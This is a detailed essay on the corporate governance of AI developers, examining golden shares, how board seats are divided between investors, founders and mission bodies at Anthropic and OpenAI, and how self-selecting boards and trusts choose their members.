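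China has relied more on the board seat. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee, but the appointee sees the board's papers, and the others know that the state can also revoke the company's licenses. The state invested in the subsidiary that operated services in China, not in ByteDance's parent company, which suggests that it cared more about seeing what the Chinese business was doing than about the group's finances. State investors have taken similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba.

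*Steward-ownership* companies use a private golden share that carries only veto rights. At the search engine Ecosia, people who work in the business hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell the company for their own profit. The Purpose Foundation, a separate body, holds 1 percent of the votes and can block a sale or any attempt to end the arrangement. It does not choose who runs Ecosia, so it needs little knowledge of the search business and has little to do in a normal year.

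Vetoes alone would be too little for an AI developer. A veto on selling the company does not affect how carefully it tests a model, and founders cannot list in advance every decision that might matter. The power to appoint directors gives influence over all of those decisions, but only through directors who may disagree with the appointer or defer to management. OpenAI's Class N stock combines the two powers, which seems safer because the vetoes still work if the Foundation has chosen its directors badly.

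### How the share can lose its power

The simplest way for a company to weaken the share without changing its wording is to enlarge the board. Under section 141(b), the bylaws set the number of directors unless the charter does. In the five-member example, adding two seats for investors would reduce the foundation's directors from three of five to three of seven. Dartmouth's trustees used this method against the alumni. A charter can prevent it by fixing the size of the board or by giving the mission body a majority of the seats, however many there are. OpenAI's Foundation is less exposed because it appoints every director and would fill any new seats.

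Creating new votes can have the same effect. Some charters authorize the board to create new series of stock and set their voting powers by resolution, without a shareholder vote. Section 221 also allows a charter to give votes to bondholders. The OpenAI Foundation's fifth veto covers only "capital stock", so the Foundation would have to rely on its sixth to stop lenders from gaining a vote on directors.

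Mergers are a less obvious danger, because they can turn a company's stock into cash or into stock of the surviving company, whose charter may contain no special class. Delaware courts read protections against this closely. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery held that a special class's right to vote on changes to its rights did not cover changes made through a merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), holders of a special class did get a vote, because the charter included the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". OpenAI's sixth veto contains similar words.

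The company could also move its business out of the board's reach. A right to elect the parent company's directors does not automatically extend to its subsidiaries. If Anthropic transferred its models to a new company and sold most of that company's voting stock, the trust would still elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but other people would control the models. The duty to warn the trust before such a transfer addresses part of this risk. OpenAI's third veto covers material assets of the group "taken as a whole", so a series of small sales might not trigger it. A stricter charter would count related sales together and require approval before any important subsidiary issued voting stock to outsiders.

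The holder can also waste the power by leaving a seat empty. Anthropic's trust was due to elect its first director in the fall of 2023, and the company announced the choice, Jay Kreps, in May 2024. The seat was empty again for months after Kreps resigned in 2026. During that vacancy, the trust's appointees lost their majority and could not hold a valid meeting by themselves, because Delaware's default rule requires four of the seven directors to be present.

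A charter could set a deadline, after which the remaining Class T directors would have to fill the seat. It could also use section 141(d), which allows directors to have unequal votes, to give the trust's directors a majority of the board's votes between them, however many are in office. The trust could then take its time over a difficult choice without losing control.

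## Dividing board seats between investors and the mission body

The power of a share that carries the right to appoint directors depends on how many seats its holder can fill. OpenAI's Foundation fills every seat on the company's board. Anthropic's trust fills four of seven, and shareholders fill the rest.

### What a minority, half or a majority can do

Suppose a board has seven directors with one vote each, and the mission body elects two of them. The other five can outvote them on everything, including the choice of chief executive. But Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to the job, so the mission body's two directors can find out what a safety test showed or how much the company spends on security. They also hear about plans before the board approves them and can make their colleagues explain themselves.

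A board's majority normally controls its committees. A Delaware board can delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, so five investor directors could move sensitive work to a committee that excludes the mission body's two directors. A charter can prevent this by reserving committee seats for the mission body's directors.

A minority of directors has much more power if some decisions need more than a simple majority. The 2024 version of Anthropic's charter required three quarters of the directors to approve any change to the trust's powers, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of five that meant four votes, so two directors could block a change.

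A mission body with half the seats can block any board motion, because a tied motion fails, but it cannot pass one on its own. It can therefore prevent the release of a powerful model if the charter requires a board vote first, but not if managers may release models unless the board stops them. A tied vote on removing the chief executive also leaves them in office.

A majority can hire and dismiss the chief executive, fill the committees and reject management's plans. But a four-to-three majority can win a vote only if all four of its directors attend and agree. With five of the seven seats, the mission body could lose one director to illness, resignation or a change of mind and still win.

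Directors may also hesitate to use a majority. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, pointed out in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* that the trust's directors, like everyone else on the board, owe duties to stockholders. The magazine concluded that they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board firing Sam Altman. That seems too strong after the Delaware ruling of July 2026, which gave informed and disinterested directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion. The trust's directors could probably dismiss a chief executive lawfully, but they might doubt that the staff and investors would accept it.

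### Anthropic's seats from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic gave its trust a board majority in stages. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 announcement, explained that a gradual start would let the company correct mistakes in an experimental structure. Anthropic also suspected that young companies work best with simple governance and need more checks as their effects on society grow. Fundraising could bring the trust's majority forward, so investors could lose control of the board sooner if they put in more money.

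In return, the same charter amendment let investors in the 2023 funding round and later rounds elect a director, so that the board would hear their views directly. Yasmin Razavi, of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, took the seat.

The trust gained the right to fill seats much faster than it filled them.

| Date | Event | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had chosen, among those in office |
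|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic creates the trust | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| July 2024 | The trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

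The trust could have chosen a majority of the board as early as November 2024. Anthropic did not announce such a majority until April 14, 2026, about 17 months later, when Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kreps stepped down on May 22, so the majority lasted 38 days.

The trust was also short of trustees for part of this time. Two of its five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left between December 2023 and April 2024, and the trust had not replaced either by the end of May. Stein-Perlman (2024) followed the delays in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* and in comments on that post. The trust was supposed to add a fifth director, but Luke Muehlhauser left the board as Kreps arrived, so the board stayed at four. The slow search may have been careful, but directors the trust had not chosen held the majority while Anthropic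 grew into one of the world's most valuable companies.

Outsiders also disagreed about which directors made up the April majority. Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president, because the trust had gained control of her seat in November 2024 and never replaced her. loops counted her among the directors elected by common shareholders and inferred that the trust had chosen Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell when he joined in February. The later filings fit loops's account better, since they put her in a seat that the trust does not fill. If Stein-Perlman was right about April, though, the trust's majority depended on one of the managers it was meant to oversee.

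The investors' single seat once carried more power than one vote. Under earlier versions of the charter, as loops describes them, certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board. The trust could then appoint at most three of the five directors, or 60 percent, so its directors could not approve anything on the list on their own. On a board of seven, the trust's four directors make up only 57 percent. The charter in force in October 2026 no longer contained this rule. The investors' director could still influence some new issues of stock, because issuing that stock without her approval would trigger protections for existing investors.

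### One empty seat

Kreps's departure turned the trust's four-to-three majority into a three-to-three split. The charter then in force gave Dario Amodei, the chief executive, an extra vote to break ties, so the three directors whom the trust had not chosen could win by four to three.

The chief executive had no extra vote when he had a conflict of interest, such as when the board was deciding whether to dismiss him. This exception would not have helped the trust's directors much, because a motion to dismiss him would fail on a three-to-three tie even without his extra vote.

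Amodei might have chosen not to vote on his own job, but Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, not of the votes cast. If he stayed and abstained, the trust's directors would still have only three votes out of six, which is too few. If he left, three out of five would be enough, but the other two directors could leave with him, and the remaining three would fall short of the four needed for a valid meeting. The trust's directors therefore could not have replaced the chief executive unless at least one of the other directors cooperated.

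A charter could give the extra vote to one of the mission body's directors instead of the chief executive. A vacancy would then leave the mission body in control, and managers would have no reason to hope for a slow replacement.

### The founders' 50.1 percent

Until Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, common and preferred shareholders voted separately for the three seats that the trust did not fill. The new charter fills all three by a single general vote, and no class of stock now carries a seat reserved for investors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a September draft of the filing assigned two of the three seats to Dario and Daniela Amodei and did not name the third director.

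The founders win the general vote because of the Class F share. Their company, the Founder LLC, owns this single share, which always carries 50.1 percent of the votes. If all the other shares have V votes between them, the Class F share needs F votes, where:

F / (F + V) = 0.501

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004 × V

The Class F share therefore has about 1.004 votes for every vote that other shareholders hold. If Anthropic issues another billion voting shares, it gains about 1.004 billion votes. Founders of many other companies hold stock with ten votes per share, and their control shrinks as they sell it or as the company issues more ordinary stock. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's co-founders could each give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote.

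A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the share, so four people can choose three directors. Even if the other three co-founders voted their own ordinary shares against the four, and every public shareholder joined them, they would lose each seat by 50.1 percent to 49.9. Public shareholders would decide only if no four co-founders agreed, because the Class F votes would then follow the split among the public's votes.

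*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the seven as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and the company often calls him a co-founder, but he has no part in the vote. The seven may name successors in a confidential ranked list, so shareholders may not know who will choose these directors in future.

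Anthropic could have kept a board seat for outside investors through *cumulative voting*, which Delaware law allows if the charter provides for it. Each shareholder gets one vote per share for every open seat and may put all of them on one candidate. When three seats are open, any group with more than a quarter of the votes can be sure of electing one director. With 49.9 percent, the public shareholders would have been sure of one seat if they voted together, and the founders would still have filled the other two.

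Anthropic's board is now divided between a trust and the founders. The founders may care more about the mission than outside investors do, but the board is also meant to supervise them, and two of them already sit on it. The trust's directors do hold some of the important positions. KSL reported in October that Narasimhan and Liddell made up the safety and risk committee and that Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, was the lead independent director. Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

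### OpenAI's investors and Microsoft's observer

OpenAI's investors elect no directors. That includes Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI Group after the 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation did.

Investors had no seats before the restructuring either. In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, but its nonprofit board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI later said that a majority of the board was independent, by which it meant that they owned no equity.

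These rules limit directors' financial interests but don't specify who chooses the directors. A board made up entirely of the chief executive's friends could satisfy both rules. A director without equity in OpenAI can also have a stake in one of its customers or suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, co-founded Sierra, a startup that has used OpenAI's models in its products.

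By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but learned that the board was firing Altman only shortly before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and his staff, which made the employees' threat to leave believable. When Altman returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a nonvoting *observer* seat on the nonprofit's board. An observer attends meetings and receives confidential papers but generally does not owe a director's duties. The board can usually ask an observer to leave during sensitive discussions.

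Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It said it had seen enough progress from the new board and no longer needed the role. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining its relationship with OpenAI at the time, which probably also influenced the decision. OpenAI decided to have no observers and to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

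An observer could have warned Microsoft of the dismissal but could not have voted against it. The warning would have addressed Microsoft's most reasonable complaint without giving it any control over the mission. But an observer from a large technology company may learn a competitor's plans.

### Two divisions that never took effect

In September 2017, OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, and its leaders were discussing creating a for-profit company. Elon Musk, then its main donor, proposed dividing the board seats in emails that became public during his lawsuit against OpenAI. Investors in the first funding round, mostly Musk himself, would appoint four directors. Common shareholders would elect three, expected to be Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman.

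Musk wrote that he would clearly have control at first but this would change quickly. The board would grow to about 12 people, or perhaps 16, reducing his four seats to a third or a quarter of the total. But adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, or six votes on a board of seven. Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new director, so he could have kept control for as long as he wanted. Brockman and Sutskever objected that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence. The talks failed, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

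DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for more independence from its owner. Its founders reportedly proposed a board divided equally among DeepMind, Google's side and independent directors. On a board of nine, DeepMind's three directors would have needed two of the three independents to win a vote, and so would Google's. The independents would have decided any dispute between the two sides, so control would have depended on who chose them and their successors. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting the new structure.

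### Whether investors should have seats

Investors who risk billions of dollars may demand a board seat in return. After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen there. But sought-after AI developers have raised billions without offering investors a vote. Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by May 2024, according to TIME, and neither had voting shares. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a May 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Critics' complaints about public shareholders' lack of influence did not prevent the company from listing.

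A developer that is running out of money is less able to refuse investors' terms. In the TIME article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked what the board would do if Anthropic needed a large technology company's money to survive. The investor could then demand seats, vetoes or a change to the trust. A mission body should therefore set a permanent limit on investors' control before a crisis, while the company is still attractive to them.

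Investors can also be good at scrutiny, because they lose money when managers hide problems. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) used new airline routes to test whether investors' involvement helps companies. A direct flight makes it easier for a venture capitalist to visit a company but does not otherwise make the company a better investment. After such routes opened, companies produced more patents and were more likely to go public or find a buyer. Because the study measures commercial success, it is clearer support for giving investors access than for giving them power over safety.

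Investors and the public sometimes have the same interests. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, The Jerusalem Post reported. Shareholders with more power might have saved the company money and protected children sooner. But investors have little reason to worry about a lawsuit unless it is likely and expensive. They may never pay for the harms Anthropic cited in 2023 to justify its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which fall on people who have no contract with the company.

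Weak voting rights do not seem to have hurt investors' returns. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable companies by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The most promising founders can probably insist on keeping control, which would explain at least some of the difference. The figures therefore do not prove that investors should have less say, but they make it hard to argue that a company needs investor control to do well.

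Another common argument for investor seats is that investors bring commercial knowledge to the board. Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that the directors who fired Altman harmed investors and also undermined the mission they were protecting. Directors with more business experience might have foreseen how staff and investors would react to the firing. However, a mission body can appoint such people itself. Anthropic's trust chose Kreps, who ran a data company, as well as Hastings and Narasimhan. Stein-Perlman worried instead that the trust was choosing too few people who knew about AI safety.

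Investors' influence without board seats is the strongest reason not to give them any. Microsoft had no director on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and still helped to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman within days. A seat adds inside information and a vote. It can also add a veto, as Anthropic's 61 percent rule did, and a veto is more dangerous to a mission body than a vote. One investor director on a board of seven, without a veto and with five directors from the mission body, would let investors be heard while the mission body kept its majority even if one of its directors resigned.

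## Filling seats on a board that chooses its own members

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. The Foundation's board also appoints its own members, so when a director leaves, the remaining directors choose the replacement.

### From an empty seat to a new director

A self-perpetuating board typically decides what kind of person it needs, searches for candidates, vets them, nominates one, votes, and then briefs the new director.

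The chair or a nominating committee usually starts by listing the current directors' skills and looking for gaps. Whoever writes that list narrows the field before anyone suggests a name. In January 2025 OpenAI presented Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, as adding financial expertise to a board that already covered AI safety, cybersecurity and regulation. A board will look for bankers if it is preparing to sell shares to the public, or for people who can judge a safety test if it is worried about dangerous models. The directors can also choose to leave the seat empty.

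The chief executive often has the most influence over the search. Part-time directors may know few people in the industry, while the chief executive knows many and can suggest candidates. A search firm widens the pool, but if managers choose and pay the firm, it has a reason to propose people they will like.

Vetting covers a candidate's record, available time and conflicts of interest, and it matters who decides what counts as a conflict. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI Group's board judges for itself whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence.

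A nominating committee normally puts forward one name for each seat. A director with doubts can only accept that person or leave the seat empty, so offering two names would give the full board more choice. OpenAI Group has agreed to have a nominating committee of independent directors, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

Each director normally has one vote, and a tie leaves the seat empty. Directors who expect to lose the vote may still keep a candidate off the board by making their opposition known early, since few people want to join a board that is divided over them.

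The new director then has to learn how the organization works, usually from its managers, who can choose which problems to show. Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties to each. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers run this training, so the company is training the people who oversee it. The Foundation could hire its own staff to brief directors, but the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

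### OpenAI's first bylaws

Someone else has to choose the first directors of a self-perpetuating board. At OpenAI, this was the job of Jonathan Levy, the *incorporator*, who signed the nonprofit's founding certificate on December 8, 2015. He presumably appointed the people the founders had agreed on. Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* names the first directors as Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

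OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws that took effect on January 4, 2016. Under these bylaws, the nonprofit's only members were its current directors, so a person became a member on joining the board and stopped being one on leaving it. Only members could elect directors, set the size of the board (between one and seven) or amend the bylaws, so directors formally voted as members when they elected a new colleague.

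The founding certificate, however, stated that OpenAI would have no members. The contradiction probably made little practical difference, because the same people held power under either document and no outsider could claim a vote.

A majority of the members present at a meeting could elect a director, provided a majority of those in office attended. On a full board of seven, four people could hold a valid meeting and three of them could fill a seat. The members could also act without a meeting or prior notice if a majority of all members signed a written consent. Four of seven directors could therefore elect a departing colleague's replacement before the other three heard about it. Ordinary board decisions made without a meeting, by contrast, needed every director's consent.

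The bylaws called for annual elections, but the voters and the candidates were largely the same people. If an election was missed, the directors stayed in office, as they would under Delaware's default rule. The board could set up a committee to recommend candidates, but did not have to.

One rule protected the seats from outsiders by barring members from selling their membership or otherwise transferring it for value. The limit of seven was weaker, because the members could raise it without anyone else's approval. They must have done so, since OpenAI had nine directors by the end of 2021.

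### Appointments and departures since 2015

OpenAI did not announce every early change to its board. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs many of them from tax filings and web pages. The table combines that timeline with OpenAI's filings and later announcements. Some early dates are only the first year or month in which a list of directors shows the change.

| Date | Joined | Left | Directors afterwards |
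|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk | | 2 |
| By August 2017 | Chris Clark | | 3 |
| By March 2019 | Greg Brockman, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever, Sue Yoon | Clark, Musk | 8 |
| By the end of 2021 | Will Hurd, Helen Toner, Shivon Zilis | Karnofsky, Yoon | 9 |
| March to July 2023 | | Hoffman, Hurd, Zilis | 6 |
| November 2023 | Larry Summers, Bret Taylor | Altman, Brockman, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 3 |
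| March 2024 | Altman (returning), Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | | 7 |
| June 2024 to January 2025 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter, Adebayo Ogunlesi | | 10 |
| During 2025 | | Simo, Summers | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | | 11 |

Some seats seem to have belonged to particular people. Karnofsky ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined the board when his organization made a large donation to OpenAI. He left in 2021, around the time Toner joined. She was a policy researcher at Georgetown University with ties to Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take over his seat. The evidence is circumstantial, but such an arrangement would be easy on a self-perpetuating board, where a departing director can suggest a successor and the others need only agree.

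### The empty seats of 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board between March and July 2023. One of them, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, said publicly that he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had also co-founded a rival AI company. But according to Albergotti (2023), in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*, Altman had insisted that he leave. If so, the chief executive created a vacancy on the board that supervised him without needing any formal power to remove a director. The conflict was a plausible reason for Hoffman to leave, but a committee of other directors could have judged it instead of Altman.

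The six remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarizes a New York Times report on the dispute. A later account, TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), is more specific but less reliable, since it is secondhand and garbles several names. It describes a year-long deadlock over which AI safety expert to add, in which Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates other directors wanted.

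If the 2016 voting rules still applied, Altman and Brockman could not have blocked a candidate with their two votes, because the other four directors could have elected one by four to two. Either at least one of the four also had doubts, or the four were unwilling to impose a new colleague on the chief executive and the chair. The second explanation seems plausible, because directors who have to work together often prefer to wait for a candidate everyone can accept, which lets a determined minority block candidates even though the bylaws give it no veto.

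The vacancies also lowered the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman in November. The four directors who dismissed him were a majority of six, but on a full board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote. Both sides had reasons to worry about who would fill the empty seats, which made agreement harder.

A board can reduce this risk with a deadline. If the directors have not filled a seat within, say, six months, the bylaws could let an outside panel choose from the candidates who passed vetting. Neither side would then gain by waiting, unless it expected the panel to favor its candidate.

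### Negotiating a replacement board

After Altman's dismissal, the four remaining directors, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner, had the power to elect new ones. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was open to returning but wanted existing directors to leave. Interim chief executive Mira Murati and two other senior executives also pressed the board to resign. The directors agreed in principle to step down, but stayed on while they vetted possible successors.

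The four directors' main leverage was their exclusive right to vote. If they had all resigned at once, nobody would have had a clear right to elect a new board, and someone might have had to ask a court to appoint one. Altman and the executives could not fill any seats, but they could make a board worthless by taking the staff elsewhere. Each side therefore needed the other to accept the new directors.

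They settled on Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair. The other two directors were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an investigation. According to Robison (2023), Taylor said the three would build "a qualified and diverse board" and improve its procedures.

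Sitting directors formally elected the new ones, as usual, but Altman, whom the board supervised, had a say in who served on it. He did not get everything he wanted, since one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed.

The deal, struck over a few days, shaped the board that now controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In March 2024 the three-person board added four directors, including Altman, and the enlarged board later chose others. Every current director except D'Angelo and Taylor got their present seat from that three-person board or from the directors who followed it.

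### One group of directors on two boards

Since the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation's directors have mostly appointed themselves to OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together.

One condition of the restructuring was that, within a year, a second director besides Zico Kolter, the head of the safety committee, would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026 by adding Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced him as a Foundation director and a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, as does Stokel-Walker's November account.

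| Role | Directors |
|---|---|
| Both boards | Bret Taylor (chair of both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
| Foundation only, with observer status at OpenAI Group | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |

OpenAI had originally said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggested that someone would give up a seat at OpenAI Group. Instead, the board added a new person. In June 2026, seven of the eight Foundation directors (about 88 percent) sat on both boards. After the summer's appointments, nine of eleven (82 percent) did, so the share fell even though two more directors had loyalties to both organizations.

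The two Foundation-only directors can ask questions and make objections public, but they lose any vote in which the other nine agree. If the Foundation's board considered replacing OpenAI Group's directors, nine of the eleven people voting would be judging their own performance. Altman's position is especially awkward because he is the chief executive and, as a Foundation director, also votes on who joins the Foundation's board. That board appoints OpenAI Group's board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive.

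Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors who sit on both boards put the company first. It adds that even conscientious people would find it hard to keep track of which duty applies at each moment.

In the overlap's favor, the shared directors know far more about the company than a separate board would, and they have not been completely passive. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Foundation's safety committee had formally requested delays to two model releases, and that nobody had resisted. According to Inside Philanthropy, at least two of the committee's members, D'Angelo and Nakasone, sit on both boards. Requesting a delay is easier, however, than deciding to replace one's colleagues or oneself.

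The July 2026 appointments show another drawback of the overlap. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs BNY, a large financial services company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation quoted Taylor as saying their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people, and it also mentioned their charitable work. Both companies are OpenAI customers and appear on its website. Their skills may well suit a company that plans to list, but the appointments also gave them two of the ten votes on the board of the charity that oversees it.

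OpenAI could have put bankers on OpenAI Group's board alone. With separate searches, the company could recruit bankers while the Foundation recruited people to oversee them. Foundation-only directors would hold a majority of an eleven-member Foundation board only if four of the nine shared directors left OpenAI Group's board or gave up their Foundation seats to people who serve only on the Foundation's board.

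### The case for self-selection

Supporters of self-selection usually argue first that it keeps a board committed to its purpose. People who have spent years working on a mission can choose successors who understand it, without having to win over voters who may care about something else. They can also recruit someone with a skill the board lacks, rather than wait for such a person to stand for election.

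OpenAI's record gives this argument only modest support. D'Angelo is the only director who has served without a break since before 2019, and nine of the eleven current directors first joined in November 2023 or later. New directors can carry on an old purpose, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with no more control than an ordinary minority shareholder. The final version let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint directors because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it, which suggests that a board that chose its own members would not have defended the nonprofit's control without outside pressure.

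A stronger argument for letting a board choose its own members is that nobody can buy the votes that elect directors. A bidder can replace a company's board by buying enough of its shares, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The board rejected the offer, and Musk could not take it to shareholders instead. This protection matters more for an AI developer than for a museum because an AI developer is valuable enough to attract many such bidders.

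Outsiders can still influence directors, as Karnofsky's seat and the events of November 2023 show. A donor can ask for a board seat in return for a grant, and staff can threaten to leave. A small board may be easier to influence than a large electorate, because a few friendships or business deals can affect most of the votes. A ban on selling seats therefore needs a conflict-of-interest policy, applied by someone other than the interested directors.

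### The case against it

The main objection to a self-perpetuating board is that it answers to no one. Its directors may avoid appointing people who would challenge them, and each agreeable director they appoint makes another such appointment more likely.

Defenders of these boards reply that directors care about their reputations and still have legal duties, which an attorney general can enforce. But courts give boards wide discretion, and if directors choose a banker when the board needs a safety researcher, a judge is unlikely to step in.

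OpenAI's board chose its own members, but in 2023 it still gave way to pressure from staff and investors. A board without voters may therefore have to answer to others in practice, and these may be the people it was supposed to resist. Elected directors would have faced the same threats, but they could at least have pointed to the voters who chose them.

Christiano's appointment is some evidence that self-selecting boards can bring in critics. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. But outside pressure helped create the seat, because the restructuring terms had obliged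 the Foundation to find a second Foundation-only director. The board also chose a critic it already knew, since Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

Founders can limit directors' freedom to choose their friends and still keep most of the protection against buyers. They could have an independent panel nominate two candidates for each seat and let the board pick one, or they could let outside bodies fill two or three seats and the board fill the rest. At OpenAI, a simpler change would be to let only the directors in Foundation-only seats nominate people for those seats. The directors who also run the company could still reject a critic, but they could not nominate a friend.

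## Choosing the trustees who appoint the directors

Founders who do not want investors or managers to choose directors can give the job to trustees, as Anthropic did. Someone then has to choose the trustees, judge their work and replace them. Putting another body above the trust would not solve this, because someone would have to appoint that body's members too. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new trustees themselves, an arrangement similar to the OpenAI Foundation's.

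### Trusts without beneficiaries

In most trusts, the beneficiaries keep watch over the trustees. If a trustee puts a child's inheritance into a friend's failing business, the child can sue to make the trustee repay it. English judges came to require that someone be able to enforce a trust in this way. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the court struck down a gift for whatever benevolent purposes the bishop chose, because nobody could enforce it in court. Charities were the main exception, since the attorney general could enforce them for the public.

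A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code permits such trusts, and Morley and colleagues cite it as the authority for letting a trust agreement name who may enforce the trust. The purpose of Anthropic's trust matches the company's own, so the trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. Someone harmed by a dangerous model would have an interest in that purpose but could not sue the trustees as a beneficiary.

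Under the 2023 terms, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust, but neither is an obvious choice to protect the mission. Stockholders have good reason to sue trustees for neglecting profit but little reason to sue them for neglecting safety. The company's board would normally decide whether the company sues, and the trustees choose most of that board.

The attorney general would have had a role if the trust were charitable, but a trust that must also look after stockholders' financial interests probably would not qualify as a charity.

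### How a trustee gets a seat

The trust has seats for five voting trustees. It also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow powers keep the trust under Delaware law.

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to redesign it and look for trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviews. The sitting trustees have chosen every trustee since, which Morley and colleagues compare to a hospital's directors choosing their successors.

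Trustees own no Anthropic stock and take no share of its profits. Anthropic said in its July 2026 announcement of a new trustee that they are paid only for their time and service. They serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees reconsider them often. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that these terms can be renewed without limit.

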